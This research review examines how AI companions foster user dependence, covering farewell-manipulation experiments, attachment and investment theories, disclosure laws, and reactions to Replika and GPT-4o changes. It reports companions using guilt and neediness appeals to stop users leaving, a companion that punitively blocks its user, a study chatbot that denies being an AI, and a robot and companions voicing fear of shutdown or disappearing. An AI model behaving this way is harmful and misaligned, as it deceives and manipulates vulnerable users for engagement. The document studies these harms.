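Attachment theory starts from distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) cites a study by Xie and Pentina, who found that distressed people who lacked human company became attached to a chatbot when its replies seemed to offer support, encouragement and security. Hwang and colleagues likewise say that people become attached to partners they see as safe and reliable, and they note that users needn't worry about annoying a companion by contacting it too often. A companion can offer all of this without appearing to have a daily life.

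Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that users become genuinely attached. In one study he cites, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, including a favourite app, game character or car, though less than a pet. They didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing it than by losing the other technologies. In another study, ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships, but Replika users did not. The Replika users had chosen the app for company, though, so the comparison can't show which of its features made them feel close to it.

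De Freitas's newer claim is about caregiving. People have one set of motives for seeking comfort and another for giving it. A celebrity can't ask an individual fan for help, but a companion can ask its user. De Freitas calls the result "caregiving-system capture", and it works like this:

1. The user comes to rely on the companion for comfort.
2. The companion displays distress, typically when the user is about to leave.
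3. The user feels responsible for the companion and wants to make it feel better.
4. Leaving now has two costs, because the user would lose a source of comfort and also abandon someone who seems to need help.

De Freitas adds that people may give a companion care they would otherwise give to other people. He thinks older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially vulnerable, because they have fewer others to look after.

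Some experimental evidence suggests that people protect machines that seem upset. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which a small humanoid robot fearfully objected to being switched off. People left it on more often than when it did not object, and many gave compassion as a reason.

The evidence about companions comes mostly from interviews and posts. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. When one told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. Another participant's companion kept asking her each morning whether she really loved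 him, and she kept swearing that she did. Namvarpour and colleagues found a post by someone who felt guilty about pursuing a classmate because it seemed to hurt the chatbot.

These people may have stayed because the companion asked for care, or they may already have been attached and so put up with the requests. De Freitas proposes two tests but reports results for neither. One is to strengthen some users' attachment experimentally and see whether displays of distress then make them stay longer. The other is to check whether feeling responsible for a companion explains why some users see less of other people, after accounting for how much comfort the companion gives them.

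The second test requires separate measures of comfort and care. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) presents a new questionnaire that lists guilt about neglecting an AI, wanting to comfort it, and regarding it as indispensable under emotional dependence. A researcher using only the total score couldn't tell whether a user needs the companion or feels needed by it.

An apparent daily life could make users more or less inclined to take care of a companion. A companion presented as a barista who has quarrelled with a friend or can't pay the rent gives the user something to worry about. But if the barista has a sister to turn to, the user has less reason to feel responsible.

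### What happens when a user says goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) provide the most direct evidence on needy companions in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, since a user can just close the app. Across three collections of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

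They then tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model playing a user chatted for four exchanges and then announced that it was leaving. PolyBuzz responded with an emotional appeal 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across these five. The sixth app, Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The conversations were too short for the appeals to have been a response to a close relationship.

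In the main experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, sent a farewell, and got one of six replies, chosen at random. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies (the neutral one was slightly different) and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

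| Reply to the farewell | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Jessie has one more thing to say | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Jessie grabs the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Jessie demands an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Jessie thinks it is too soon to leave | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Jessie needs the user | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

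Every appeal kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. But the needy one ("I exist solely for you, remember?") had the smallest effect, and it made people much more inclined to quit. Guilt didn't explain any of the extra time or messages. These results don't fit the caregiving theory, which would lead us to expect the needy appeal to work best, and through guilt. De Freitas and colleagues had suspected that people would feel guilty only in a closer relationship than 15 minutes can produce. They may be right, but the experiment still wouldn't support the caregiving theory.

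In the most effective reply, Jessie said there was one more thing to say, and people stayed to find out what it was. Curiosity, but not enjoyment, explained part of this effect. One hook that De Freitas and colleagues quote is about the companion's day. The companion mentions having taken a selfie and asks whether the user wants to see it. The barista's day could supply a new hook like this every evening.

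But curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation if they perceive an intention to manipulate them, according to an announcement of a talk by De Freitas in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026). A user who notices that the barista always starts its best stories at bedtime may stop staying up to hear them.

Politeness also kept some people talking. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after an appeal. In 42.8% of them the person answered politely, and in 75.4% the person repeated that they were leaving. One person whose arm Jessie had grabbed offered to come back after eight that evening. This behaviour fits Reeves and Nass's account and shows how a social response can lengthen a conversation. But it added only about a minute to this one, and repeating a goodbye before closing an app isn't a sign of dependence.

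### What the user would lose by leaving

The psychologist Caryl Rusbult developed the investment model to explain why people stay in relationships, including some that make them unhappy. In simplified form:

commitment = satisfaction + investments − alternatives

Satisfaction is how well the benefits of a relationship, minus its drawbacks, compare with what someone expects from one. Investments are what they would lose by ending it, such as shared memories, mutual friends and years of effort. Alternatives are how well they could do with another partner, with friends or alone.

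Suppose a user rates each of these from 0 to 10 (the numbers are invented). In the first week, the user enjoys the barista's company (7), has invested little (1) and has a reasonable social life (5), so commitment is 7 + 1 − 5 = 3. A year later, the user enjoys it much less (3) but has invested a lot (8) and let some friendships lapse (3), so commitment has risen to 3 + 8 − 3 = 8. The Media Equation has no comparable explanation for why someone would stay with a companion they no longer enjoy.

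A displayed daily life could affect all three terms. The stories may be rewarding. They also give the user more to lose, because somebody who leaves will never find out whether the barista's friend got the lease on the new shop. Following the stories can make the user's alternatives worse by taking time they could spend with their own friends. Alternatives may also get worse if a chatbot raises the user's expectations of people. Namvarpour and colleagues paraphrase a post whose writer got most of what they wanted from a chatbot and found that real people now had trouble meeting their expectations.

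Companies can also make users invest money. One participant in Chen and Hiniker's study had an AI boyfriend who angrily blocked her whenever they argued. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more. Under Rusbult's model, what she invested in each reconciliation would make it harder to leave him after the next argument.

Another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of investment. In it, 1,160 people talked to the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, and the companion then gave either a neutral reply or the promise of one more thing. The promise was equally effective at keeping people talking after both lengths of chat. But ten extra minutes is very little investment, and people may be curious about what the companion was going to say however well they know it. A better test would give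 two groups the same events over three months, one as a continuing story and the other as separate anecdotes, and then compare how hard each group found it to stop using the companion.

Many people are committed to a choir or a marriage without being harmed by it, so commitment is not the same as dependence. The model describes one way a user could get stuck, but a researcher would still have to show that the user wants to leave or is worse off for staying.

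### A companion with other things to do

A daily life seems to give users more reasons to return to a companion. But a companion might be easier to leave alone if its daily life made it behave like people with jobs and friends, who are busy, have their own opinions and can manage without us for a while.

Knox and colleagues suggest several such designs, in which a companion could become more independent over time, develop a preference for long periods of downtime, or reach a natural end to its story. They mention the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet from the 1990s, as a precedent. A neglected Tamagotchi died, which upset children, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and moved out. Knox and colleagues offer these designs as hypotheses and haven't tested whether they reduce dependence.

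A daily life could probably make the most difference by limiting when the companion is available. Namvarpour and colleagues open their study with a teenager who turns to an AI companion at two in the morning with something that feels impossible to tell another person. A companion presented as a barista who opens the shop at six should be asleep then. If the app enforced this, the teenager would have to wait, wake somebody up or cope alone. Some users would learn that they can manage, or would get into the habit of calling a friend. Others have no friend to call, and an unreachable companion might only make their night worse.

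Research on delayed replies leaves the question open because the delays last only seconds. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, describes chatbots that waited about as long as a person would before replying. People found them more human and were more satisfied with the conversation. Replika also pauses slightly, for the same reason. *Beyond Words* (2025) reports similar findings and notes that the participants knew they were talking to a bot. A short wait is therefore itself a social cue and could make a companion more appealing. Waiting eight hours for a companion's shift to end is a very different experience, and these studies don't show whether people would find it charming, do something else, or switch to another app.

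Making a companion unavailable is also risky. According to attachment theory, people become anxious and seek more reassurance when someone they rely on responds only some of the time. De Freitas applies this to AI companions and recommends that designers keep them consistently available and remove guilt appeals. When the boyfriend blocked his user, she worked harder to get him back. Nguyen and colleagues quote a user who complained to an AI that it no longer sent "messages, gifts, flowers, and poems." By this reasoning, a companion who works as a barista from six to two every weekday may be safe, because the user knows when it will be back. A companion that disappears without warning and returns full of affection could be worse than one with no daily life.

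A companion with a life might also flatter its user less, but only if the developer separately added disagreement, refusals and real absences. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants turned to her companion more often because he reliably took her side against her boyfriend. A friend with his own experience of relationships might have told her that she was being unfair. A language model that plays a barista can still agree with everything the user writes, and a company that earns money from time spent in the app has little reason to change that.

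### A life that goes on and a life spent waiting

Arguments that a companion's daily life protects users and arguments that it harms them often concern different kinds of life. A companion who works as a barista might have a life independent of the user, with a job, friends and evenings that would be much the same if the user had never downloaded the app. Another barista's life might revolve around the user, with days spent checking for messages and writing in a diary about missing the user.

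A Replika user quoted by Knox and colleagues was troubled by the second kind. The user wanted the companion to be able to go on without them and not "curl up in a ball in the corner of her virtual space" forever. Evidence that the companion had friends and plans might have relieved this user.

The two kinds can be hard to separate. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a companion who recommended a restaurant he had supposedly visited on a business trip with colleagues. But she came to feel that his sense of time depended almost entirely on his conversations with her, so having colleagues in his backstory evidently didn't make him seem self-sufficient. Even the simulated chef built by He et al., which had a job and acquaintances, reminded one participant of a friend always waiting at home.

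Kind remarks can have the same ambiguity. Knox and colleagues suggest that a well-designed companion might tell the user to enjoy an evening with friends and add, "I'll be here when you get back." The remark encourages time apart but portrays the companion as having nothing else to do. A companion in Chen and Hiniker's study told its user that it would be good for her to go out and talk to people, then reminded her that she would always have it. A companion with its own plans, such as a barista going to the cinema that evening, could have encouraged her to go out without adding that reminder.

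The theories make different predictions about the two:

| Theory | The companion's life goes on without the user | The companion waits for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Media Equation | Social responses such as politeness | Much the same |
| Parasocial relationships | A stronger habit, because there is always news | A weaker habit, because there is little to report |
| Attachment | Weaker attachment if the companion is really unreachable, otherwise little change | Stronger attachment if waiting makes it seem reliable |
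| Caregiving | Less guilt, unless its life keeps going wrong | More guilt about leaving |
| Investment | More to lose as the story grows | More to lose as the user puts effort into reassuring it |

The goodbye experiments suggest that a waiting companion would drive many people away, while one with news would keep them. Surveys of current users could therefore be misleading. As an invented example, suppose that 100 people try each version. The waiting companion puts off 70, and 6 of the 30 who stay become dependent. The companion with news puts off 30, and 5 of the 70 who stay become dependent. A survey of current users would find dependence in 20% of the first group and 7% of the second, although the two versions made almost the same number of people dependent. A companion could thus be less risky for each person who keeps using it and still do nearly as much harm, because more people keep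 using it.

To help tell the theories apart, researchers could ask users of an ordinary companion to stay away for a week, and tell half of them beforehand that the companion would be spending that week at the seaside with friends. If users find it hard to stay away because they feel responsible for the companion, this news should make the week easier. If they mainly miss being comforted, it should make little difference. If they come back for the stories, it could make the week harder, since they would want to hear about the trip.

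## Whether knowing that it is a machine protects users

A user who hears that the barista is spending a week at the seaside presumably knows that the barista doesn't exist. The Media Equation gives us reason to doubt that this knowledge protects people from dependence, or that companies could reduce the risk by reminding users of it, because mindless responses don't rest on a belief that anyone is there. Most users don't believe the companion is a person, so a reminder that it is software should leave their social responses much as they were.

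Under the Media Equation, people can override a social response with some effort, so a reminder that the companion is a machine might work for as long as the user keeps it in mind. It would then work worst for someone exhausted at two in the morning, when a dependent user may be most likely to open the app.

Dependence could rest on what users believe about a companion even if politeness doesn't. The Replika users who felt guilty about deleting their companion seem to have thought, or half thought, that it would suffer. Telling them that it isn't human doesn't rule this out, since dogs aren't human and can suffer. Telling them that it can't suffer would address the guilt more directly, and telling them that the app made up the companion's account of yesterday's work shift would address the belief that it has a daily life. Nearly all the experiments concern only whether people think they are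 talking to a human or a machine.

### What a label changes

Shechtman and Horowitz found that people do more to build a relationship when they think a human is replying. Newer experiments have measured the effect of telling people whether a human or a machine is replying.

In the second experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, 334 students answered eight personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory, and read a partner's answer to each. The researchers told some students that the partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of who had written the answers. Students then rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, arranged from least to most overlap. The average rating was 4.17 with the human label and 3.72 with the AI label, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

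Closeness still grew under both labels, by 1.21 points during the conversation when students thought their partner was human and by 1.03, about 85% as much, when they thought it was an AI. The partners had invented biographies, with a name, a home town and a degree subject. Students who believed they were talking to an AI read about its human life and felt closer to it afterwards, much as a Musona user might. But Kleinert and colleagues didn't test an AI without a biography, so the questions alone might have had the same effect.

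Labels have effects of similar size in other studies. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as more empathic when they thought a human had written it than when they thought an AI had (d = 0.27). In an experiment described in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, an AI wrote all the sympathetic replies, but people found the ones labelled as human more empathetic. However, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites a study in which people benefited from a 25-minute emotional conversation whether they believed their partner was an AI or a human.

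Even a quarter of a standard deviation, a small change in the average, can make a large difference at the extremes. Suppose that dependence scores follow a bell curve and that 3% of users score above the threshold for dependence. If a one-line reminder lowered everyone's score by a quarter of a standard deviation, only about 1.7% would still be above the threshold.

But the experiments measured closeness and empathy, not dependence. If only three tenths of the effect carried over to dependence, the share would fall from 3% to 2.5%. The participants were also meeting their partner for the first time. A label can shape a first impression, but someone who has talked to the barista every night for a year has already formed one. Kleinert and colleagues excluded people with mental health problems, who may be among those who most need protection.

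Knowing that something is a machine can also make people less restrained. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) describes a study of conversations with a chatbot called Jabberwacky. People insulted it more often and more aggressively than they insult each other, and the researchers concluded that users "were aware their words were harmless." The Media Equation doesn't easily explain this, because people who treated the chatbot like a person would have been more polite. The same knowledge might also deepen a relationship, because people who think their words have no consequences can tell a machine things they would never tell a friend.

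### Attached to something they know is software

For *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 103 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, and interviewed 15 from each group. Everyone surveyed had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month, which gave them plenty of time to think about what it was.

The Replika users rated their love for the chatbot at 6.6 out of 10 on average, but they slightly disagreed that it was a person, averaging 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The interviews show that the same person can love a chatbot and doubt that it is a person, which the averages alone couldn't establish because the love and the doubt could have come from different users. One man described himself as married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with her, yet he wasn't ready to believe that she really had thoughts and emotions.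 A ChatGPT user who doubted that the chatbot was alive said that deleting the app would feel like "killing it."

Manoli and colleagues use the term "bounded personhood" for a strong attachment to a chatbot combined with a refusal to grant it "real" human qualities. Many interviewees said that the conversation felt real while it lasted and that they began to doubt it when they stopped to think. This is close to what Reeves and Nass would expect. However, a man who calls himself married to a chatbot has presumably thought about the relationship a good deal, so a lack of reflection may not explain his attachment.

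One interview shows that knowing a companion is a machine can give little protection when it appears to have plans of its own. A 50-year-old woman asked her Replika whether, if he loved her unconditionally, he shouldn't advise her to delete the app. He replied that he wanted to go on vacation for a week or two. She was heartbroken and pleaded for forgiveness, then erased the conversation from his memory. Knowing that he was software didn't prevent her distress, but it gave her a way to end it that she wouldn't have had with a human partner.

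Some of these users saw their companion as more than a program. About half of the Replika interviewees thought that it had genuine humanlike qualities, and 27% of the Replika users in the survey believed that some AI was already sentient, compared with 9% of the ChatGPT users. They knew that Replika wasn't human, but some of them thought that it could feel, and a notice repeating that it isn't human would give those users no reason to change their minds.

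A more serious limitation is that the sample excludes anyone who tried Replika, couldn't forget that it was a program and deleted it after two days. Suppose that 1,000 people download a companion and that knowing it is software puts off 900 of them. Interviews with the remaining 100 would find people who are attached to it despite knowing what it is, and we might conclude that knowing makes no difference, even though it had protected the other 900. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) has the same limitation, because it analyzes online discussions whose writers found their talks with AI emotionally important despite knowing that it was artificial. These studies show that knowing doesn't protect everyone, but they can't show how many people it does protect.

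### A month with a companion that claimed to have a body

People might react differently to learning how a companion works than to being reminded that it is a machine. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted with a companion called Day for about a month, averaging nine sessions and 3.4 hours of conversation. They knew from the consent form that Day was an AI that mimicked human behaviour, but not that it was following a hidden strategy.

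Before each session, a language model read the participant's earlier chats and wrote a psychological profile, a list of shared memories, and goals for the next conversation. Under one strategy, Day kept pursuing a topic even when the participant tried to move on. Under the other, it often changed the subject and sometimes said it was bored. The researchers switched strategies on fixed dates, so 18 of the 22 participants experienced both.

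Day did claim a life of its own. Its instructions specified that it had a body, could eat, sleep and feel pain, and was "a real person". When Day mentioned leftover pizza in one chat, the participant asked how an AI could eat pizza. Day denied being an AI and suggested that the participant might be unwell. But the model made up such details as it went along instead of drawing them from a simulated day, and Day spent most of its time asking about the participant's life. The study is therefore better evidence about claiming a human body than about having news to tell every evening.

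Five of the 22 objected to these claims. One participant disliked hearing that Day had just made coffee and said an AI shouldn't pretend to be a real person. Another thought Day's story about lunch should have made the conversation more immersive but "had the opposite effect." By contrast, people in the trial of the exercise counsellor hardly thought it dishonest for the character to tell stories about its own life. Day may have bothered people more because it also denied being an AI, and because today's users know that a chatbot could have told the truth.

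Other participants responded socially to Day despite knowing that it was a machine. One man stopped teasing it with absurd stories because the teasing felt like being mean to someone. A woman felt that she had hurt Day's feelings and needed to make up for it. Both changed their behavior without believing that Day was human, which fits the Media Equation. Unlike the participants in the original politeness experiment, however, they noticed their feelings toward the machine and could describe them.

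At the end, Yun and colleagues interviewed each participant for about 40 minutes. They went through the person's own chats, showed excerpts from other people's, and finally revealed Day's profile of them, its memories, its strategy and its goals. All 22 saw their conversations differently afterwards, but not in the same way:

- One woman called Day "the mastermind of our conversation". She had often felt dragged along by its questions, and thought that seeing the plan in advance would have helped her organise her replies.
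- Another participant said it didn't matter, because you don't need to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one.
- A third liked the design but would have preferred not to know, for fear of constantly looking for hooks in the conversation.

Eleven people became more critical of moments when Day had seemed to learn from them, since some of its apparent tact was just the strategy of changing the subject. But 16 still thought Day had adapted to them in a meaningful way, and people kept saying that it "wanted depth" or had "decided to move on".

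The disclosure changed what people thought about their conversations, but they still described Day as if it had intentions. It is unknown whether it would have made anyone less dependent, because Yun and colleagues didn't measure dependence and the disclosure came after the chats were over, when nobody could use Day less. The volunteers were also mostly in their twenties and were paid to take part. A participant who is unbothered after a month with Day is in a very different position from someone who has relied on a companion since a divorce.

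Learning how a companion works doesn't always make it less appealing. Two people described the simulated chef more warmly after hearing about its life. If a company explained how it simulates the barista's day, some users might be disenchanted and others impressed.

### Reminders for lonely users

In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius, who led the study of dependence among Replika users, and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued that reminding users that a chatbot isn't human may not help and could do harm. Their main point is that people in relationships with chatbots already know this and become attached anyway. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the paper.

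They also suggest that reminders could strengthen the attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. One of Day's users said he found certain things easier to say to an AI than to a person who might be in his class the next week. Another told Day about her relationship because she didn't want her friends to think badly of her.

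The label experiment doesn't support this idea, but it doesn't rule it out. Students who thought their partner was an AI were no more open than those who thought it was human. They used about the same proportion of personal and emotional words, and they wrote slightly less (182 words compared with 198). But the questions were meant for getting to know a stranger, and people have little reason to hide something like a treasured memory from their classmates. A question about something shameful would be a better test.

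Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most about isolated people. Someone who sees a chatbot as their only support may feel even more alone when reminded that it isn't a person. In the most extreme cases, they warn, a reminder that the companion is out of reach in this world could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They think reminders are probably less risky in less emotional conversations, so a notice might be harmless during a chat about the barista's difficult customer but not during a crisis.

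This worry is reasonable, but it rests on argument rather than a measured effect. Attached users know what their companion is, but a reminder could still help by bringing to mind something they aren't thinking about, just as a warning on a cigarette packet might help smokers who already know the risks. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers themselves want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them.

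A trial could randomly assign companion users to see no reminder, a notice that the companion isn't human, or a notice that its daily life is fictional. It would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. It would also need enough isolated people to analyse separately, because a notice that helped most users slightly but hurt a lonely minority could look harmless on average. Researchers would also need to record who left the app and where they went, because if a notice drives a lonely user to a rival app without one, the first app's dependence figures will improve while the user is no better off.

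### What companies must tell users

Lawmakers have acted without such a trial. UW-Milwaukee describes New York and California as requiring regular reminders that a chatbot isn't human, but the two laws differ. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation with an AI companion, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California's SB 243, as passed in October 2025, requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking they were talking to a human. For users the company knows to be minors, it also requires a reminder at least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break.

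China's internet regulator proposed broader rules in a December 2025 draft. Companies would have to tell users clearly that they are interacting with an AI, display a pop-up reminder when they detect signs of excessive dependence, and suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use. A reminder triggered by signs of dependence would reach people at risk more often than one on a timer. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, it might also reach them when it could do the most harm.

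All these notices concern what the companion is, whereas a fictional daily life is a claim about what it has been doing. The barista app could display a notice that the user isn't talking to a human and tell a story about the evening shift in the next message. The story wouldn't contradict the notice, because the user could take the story as fiction or as something that happened to a character in a simulation. Day's denial that it was an AI would directly contradict the notice.

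Under California's rule for adults, a companion's stories about its daily life might be what makes a notice necessary, because a companion that mentions its shift, its sister and its sore feet is more likely to mislead a reasonable person than one that doesn't. Once the company has given the notice, the rule doesn't require it to stop the stories or label them as invented. A companion can also have a full daily life without pretending to be human. Nobody is likely to mistake Tolan's animated alien for a person, but it can have as much news to tell each evening as the barista.

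## Where the comparison with ordinary relationships fails

An AI companion presented as a barista, with a sister and sore feet, resembles a friend with a job, and the four-link inference relies on that resemblance. Even if the Media Equation is completely right and a user responds to the barista's news exactly as they would to a friend's, the user could still become more dependent on the barista, because what the other party does also affects dependence. A job gives a friend something to talk about, but it also takes up most of the friend's day, introduces them to other people and sometimes moves them to another city. An app can give its companion stories about work without any of these other effects.

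### Time and attention

A friend who works evenings can't answer the phone during a shift. Suppose someone needs comfort on ten evenings a month and this friend is working on seven of them. On those seven, the person has to call somebody else or cope alone, whatever either of them would prefer. An AI companion with unlimited chat is available on all ten, even if its fictional schedule has it working on seven.

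Users can also change a companion's plans. The simulated chef's program recalculates the chef's day as soon as it accepts a user's suggestion. For *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues interviewed 13 people in relationships with general-purpose chatbots, surveyed 43, and analysed about 42,000 Reddit posts and comments. Many users wrote standing instructions for how the companion should behave, or used code words to bring back its usual personality. A user could just as easily write that the barista has the night off. If the app didn't allow this, the user could move the character to another service, as some people in the study did after updates they disliked.

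Some people preferred to discover their companion's character gradually rather than control it, and a few described being "called out" by it as a milestone. These users might let a companion that works as a barista finish its shift instead of interrupting it. But the shift limits their access only as long as they choose to respect it, and someone in distress at midnight has the most reason to override it.

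A friend who spends time with other people has less time for you. An AI companion can talk to any number of people without keeping anyone waiting, but users may still mind sharing it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 302 users of companion apps each imagined one of three updates. Expected mourning for the original companion was 14 out of 100 when the companion stayed the same, 21 when it became better at understanding language, and 40 when it became able to talk to over 8,000 other users at once and be deeply in love with over 600 of them.

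These were imagined reactions to a sudden change, so a barista who has had a boyfriend from the start may not upset anyone. Still, the result would give a developer a commercial reason to limit the barista's friends to people who never compete with the user, which would make the barista's life less like a friend's.

### Places and people

A friend's daily life can make you less dependent on that friend because you can meet other people through it. You can visit the coffee shop where the friend works, and at the friend's birthday you may meet the sister and the colleague you have heard stories about. Some of these people may become your friends too, and then you have someone else to call when the first friend is busy. Visiting also lets you check the stories, but this probably matters less for dependence, since people sometimes rely heavily on someone they know to be a liar.

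The barista's sister is another character in the same app. A Musona user who pays for an introduction to one of the barista's friends can gain a second companion, but the same company provides them all. If it closes, the user loses everybody on the same day.

Companions do help some people connect with other humans. People interviewed by Lee and colleagues felt less alone after joining online groups for AI relationships, and one said their companion had helped them be "more social with humans". But people who give up their companion may find it hard to keep the friends they made in such a group, where everyone talks about companions.

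The Reddit comparison in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* also had mixed results on this. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Replika users wrote increasingly about relationships, though this doesn't necessarily mean they had more of them. Their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than comparison groups' posts.

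### What the other party can lose

A friend who hears about the same quarrel every night for a month gets tired of it, and may say so, change the subject or stop answering. Most people know this, so they limit their complaints and ask how the friend is doing. An AI companion never gets tired, so its user has no practical need to do either.

*Processed Empathy*, a position paper by O'Driscoll and Dechant, traces this difference to biology. Living things have to work to stay alive, and what happens to them matters to them because they can be hurt or die. O'Driscoll and Dechant think genuine care for others grows out of this shared vulnerability. A program has nothing to lose, so in their view it can only imitate care.

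Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that companions make people dependent. People can depend on things that cannot care about them, as smokers depend on cigarettes, and many people with devoted parents can do without them for weeks.

O'Driscoll and Dechant also make the more practical argument that a companion relieves loneliness and anxiety for the moment by reliably rewarding the user with attention and agreement. Human relationships then seem harder, so the user avoids them, gets less practice at handling conflict and needs the companion more. This could produce dependence even if the companion's care were genuine. However, the paper reports no new data, and O'Driscoll and Dechant accept that a companion could instead be a safe place to practise conversation.

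A displayed daily life can make a companion seem to have something to lose. The barista, for example, might seem afraid of being sacked. Lee and colleagues report that some companions voiced a fear of disappearing, and that these expressions of vulnerability often deepened the bond. When a friend is in trouble, we worry about them, but they also have less energy for our problems. The barista's troubles can cause the same worry without making it less ready to listen.

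### A company that decides how the friend behaves

Friends can flatter and manipulate us, but a company can also test ten versions of a story on thousands of people to see which one brings the most of them back. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that companion companies have a conflict of interest, which they call the engagement-wellbeing paradox. The companies sell relief from loneliness but can earn more if customers keep needing it. They can also change a companion's personality, price or rules without asking the user, who is the only one who can get hurt.

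As evidence, Muldoon and Parke cite a study of Google Play reviews that found roughly 800 reports of Replika introducing unwanted sexual content and ignoring requests to stop. They also describe users who received unprompted voice messages they had to pay to hear. Giving a companion a daily life would create more such opportunities for a company. The company could, for instance, time the barista's quarrel with the sister to peak on the last day of a free trial. There is no evidence that any company does this.

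The companies have a reasonable defence, and Muldoon and Parke concede part of it. Companions may offer cheap support to people who have little, and a company that makes something its customers value serves them to some extent. Making users miserable can also be bad for business. In the goodbye experiments, the companion's needy reply made people much more inclined to quit.

The strength of the conflict also depends on how the company charges. With a flat subscription, an extra hour of conversation adds computing costs but no revenue, so the most profitable customers are those who keep paying but rarely chat. With advertising, every hour earns money. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about 3 cents per hour of use, and that advertising could raise this fivefold. For a user who chats two hours a day, that would be a rise from about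 $1.80 a month to $9.

A company can also use its control to reduce dependence. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) notes that OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In September 2025 OpenAI also confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models when a conversation became emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. But OpenAI sells a general assistant, and Muldoon and Parke exclude such products from their argument because the financial incentives differ. OpenAI's conduct is therefore weak evidence about a company that sells only companionship. Muldoon and Parke also don't compare dependence between apps with different business models, so their argument doesn't show how much the incentives matter.

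### When a companion changes overnight

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Luka, the developer, then removed erotic role-play worldwide. Companions that had been flirting with their users now replied "let's change the subject", and many users felt rejected. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

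De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) before the change to 63 (0.65%) after it. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) correctly describes the increase in share as five-fold, but the starting figure was tiny. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, about five times the number that mentioned mental health problems after the change. The share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level on almost every day until the data ended, so the study can't show how long the distress lasted.

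A larger study, which Boles reported for Harvard in September 2026, covers 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of two updates, the Replika change and the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Users of both described a chatbot that was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health. De Freitas, who led the study, warns that these mentions are not diagnoses and that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than most.

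Three other studies counted how many posts about GPT-4o expressed attachment. Naito's *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected 150 posts, nearly all from X, from the first 48 hours after OpenAI withdrew the model. Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied nine days of English posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o, which users adopted to demand the model's return. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Wu followed the same hashtag in 38 languages until the end of March.

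| Study | Posts | What the study counted | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naito, Japanese | 74 | Emotional dependency or attachment | 78% |
| Naito, English | 76 | Emotional dependency or attachment | 38% |
| Lai | 1,482 | Relational attachment | 27% |
| Wu | 57,419 | Trust or relational continuity as a reason to keep the model | 15% |

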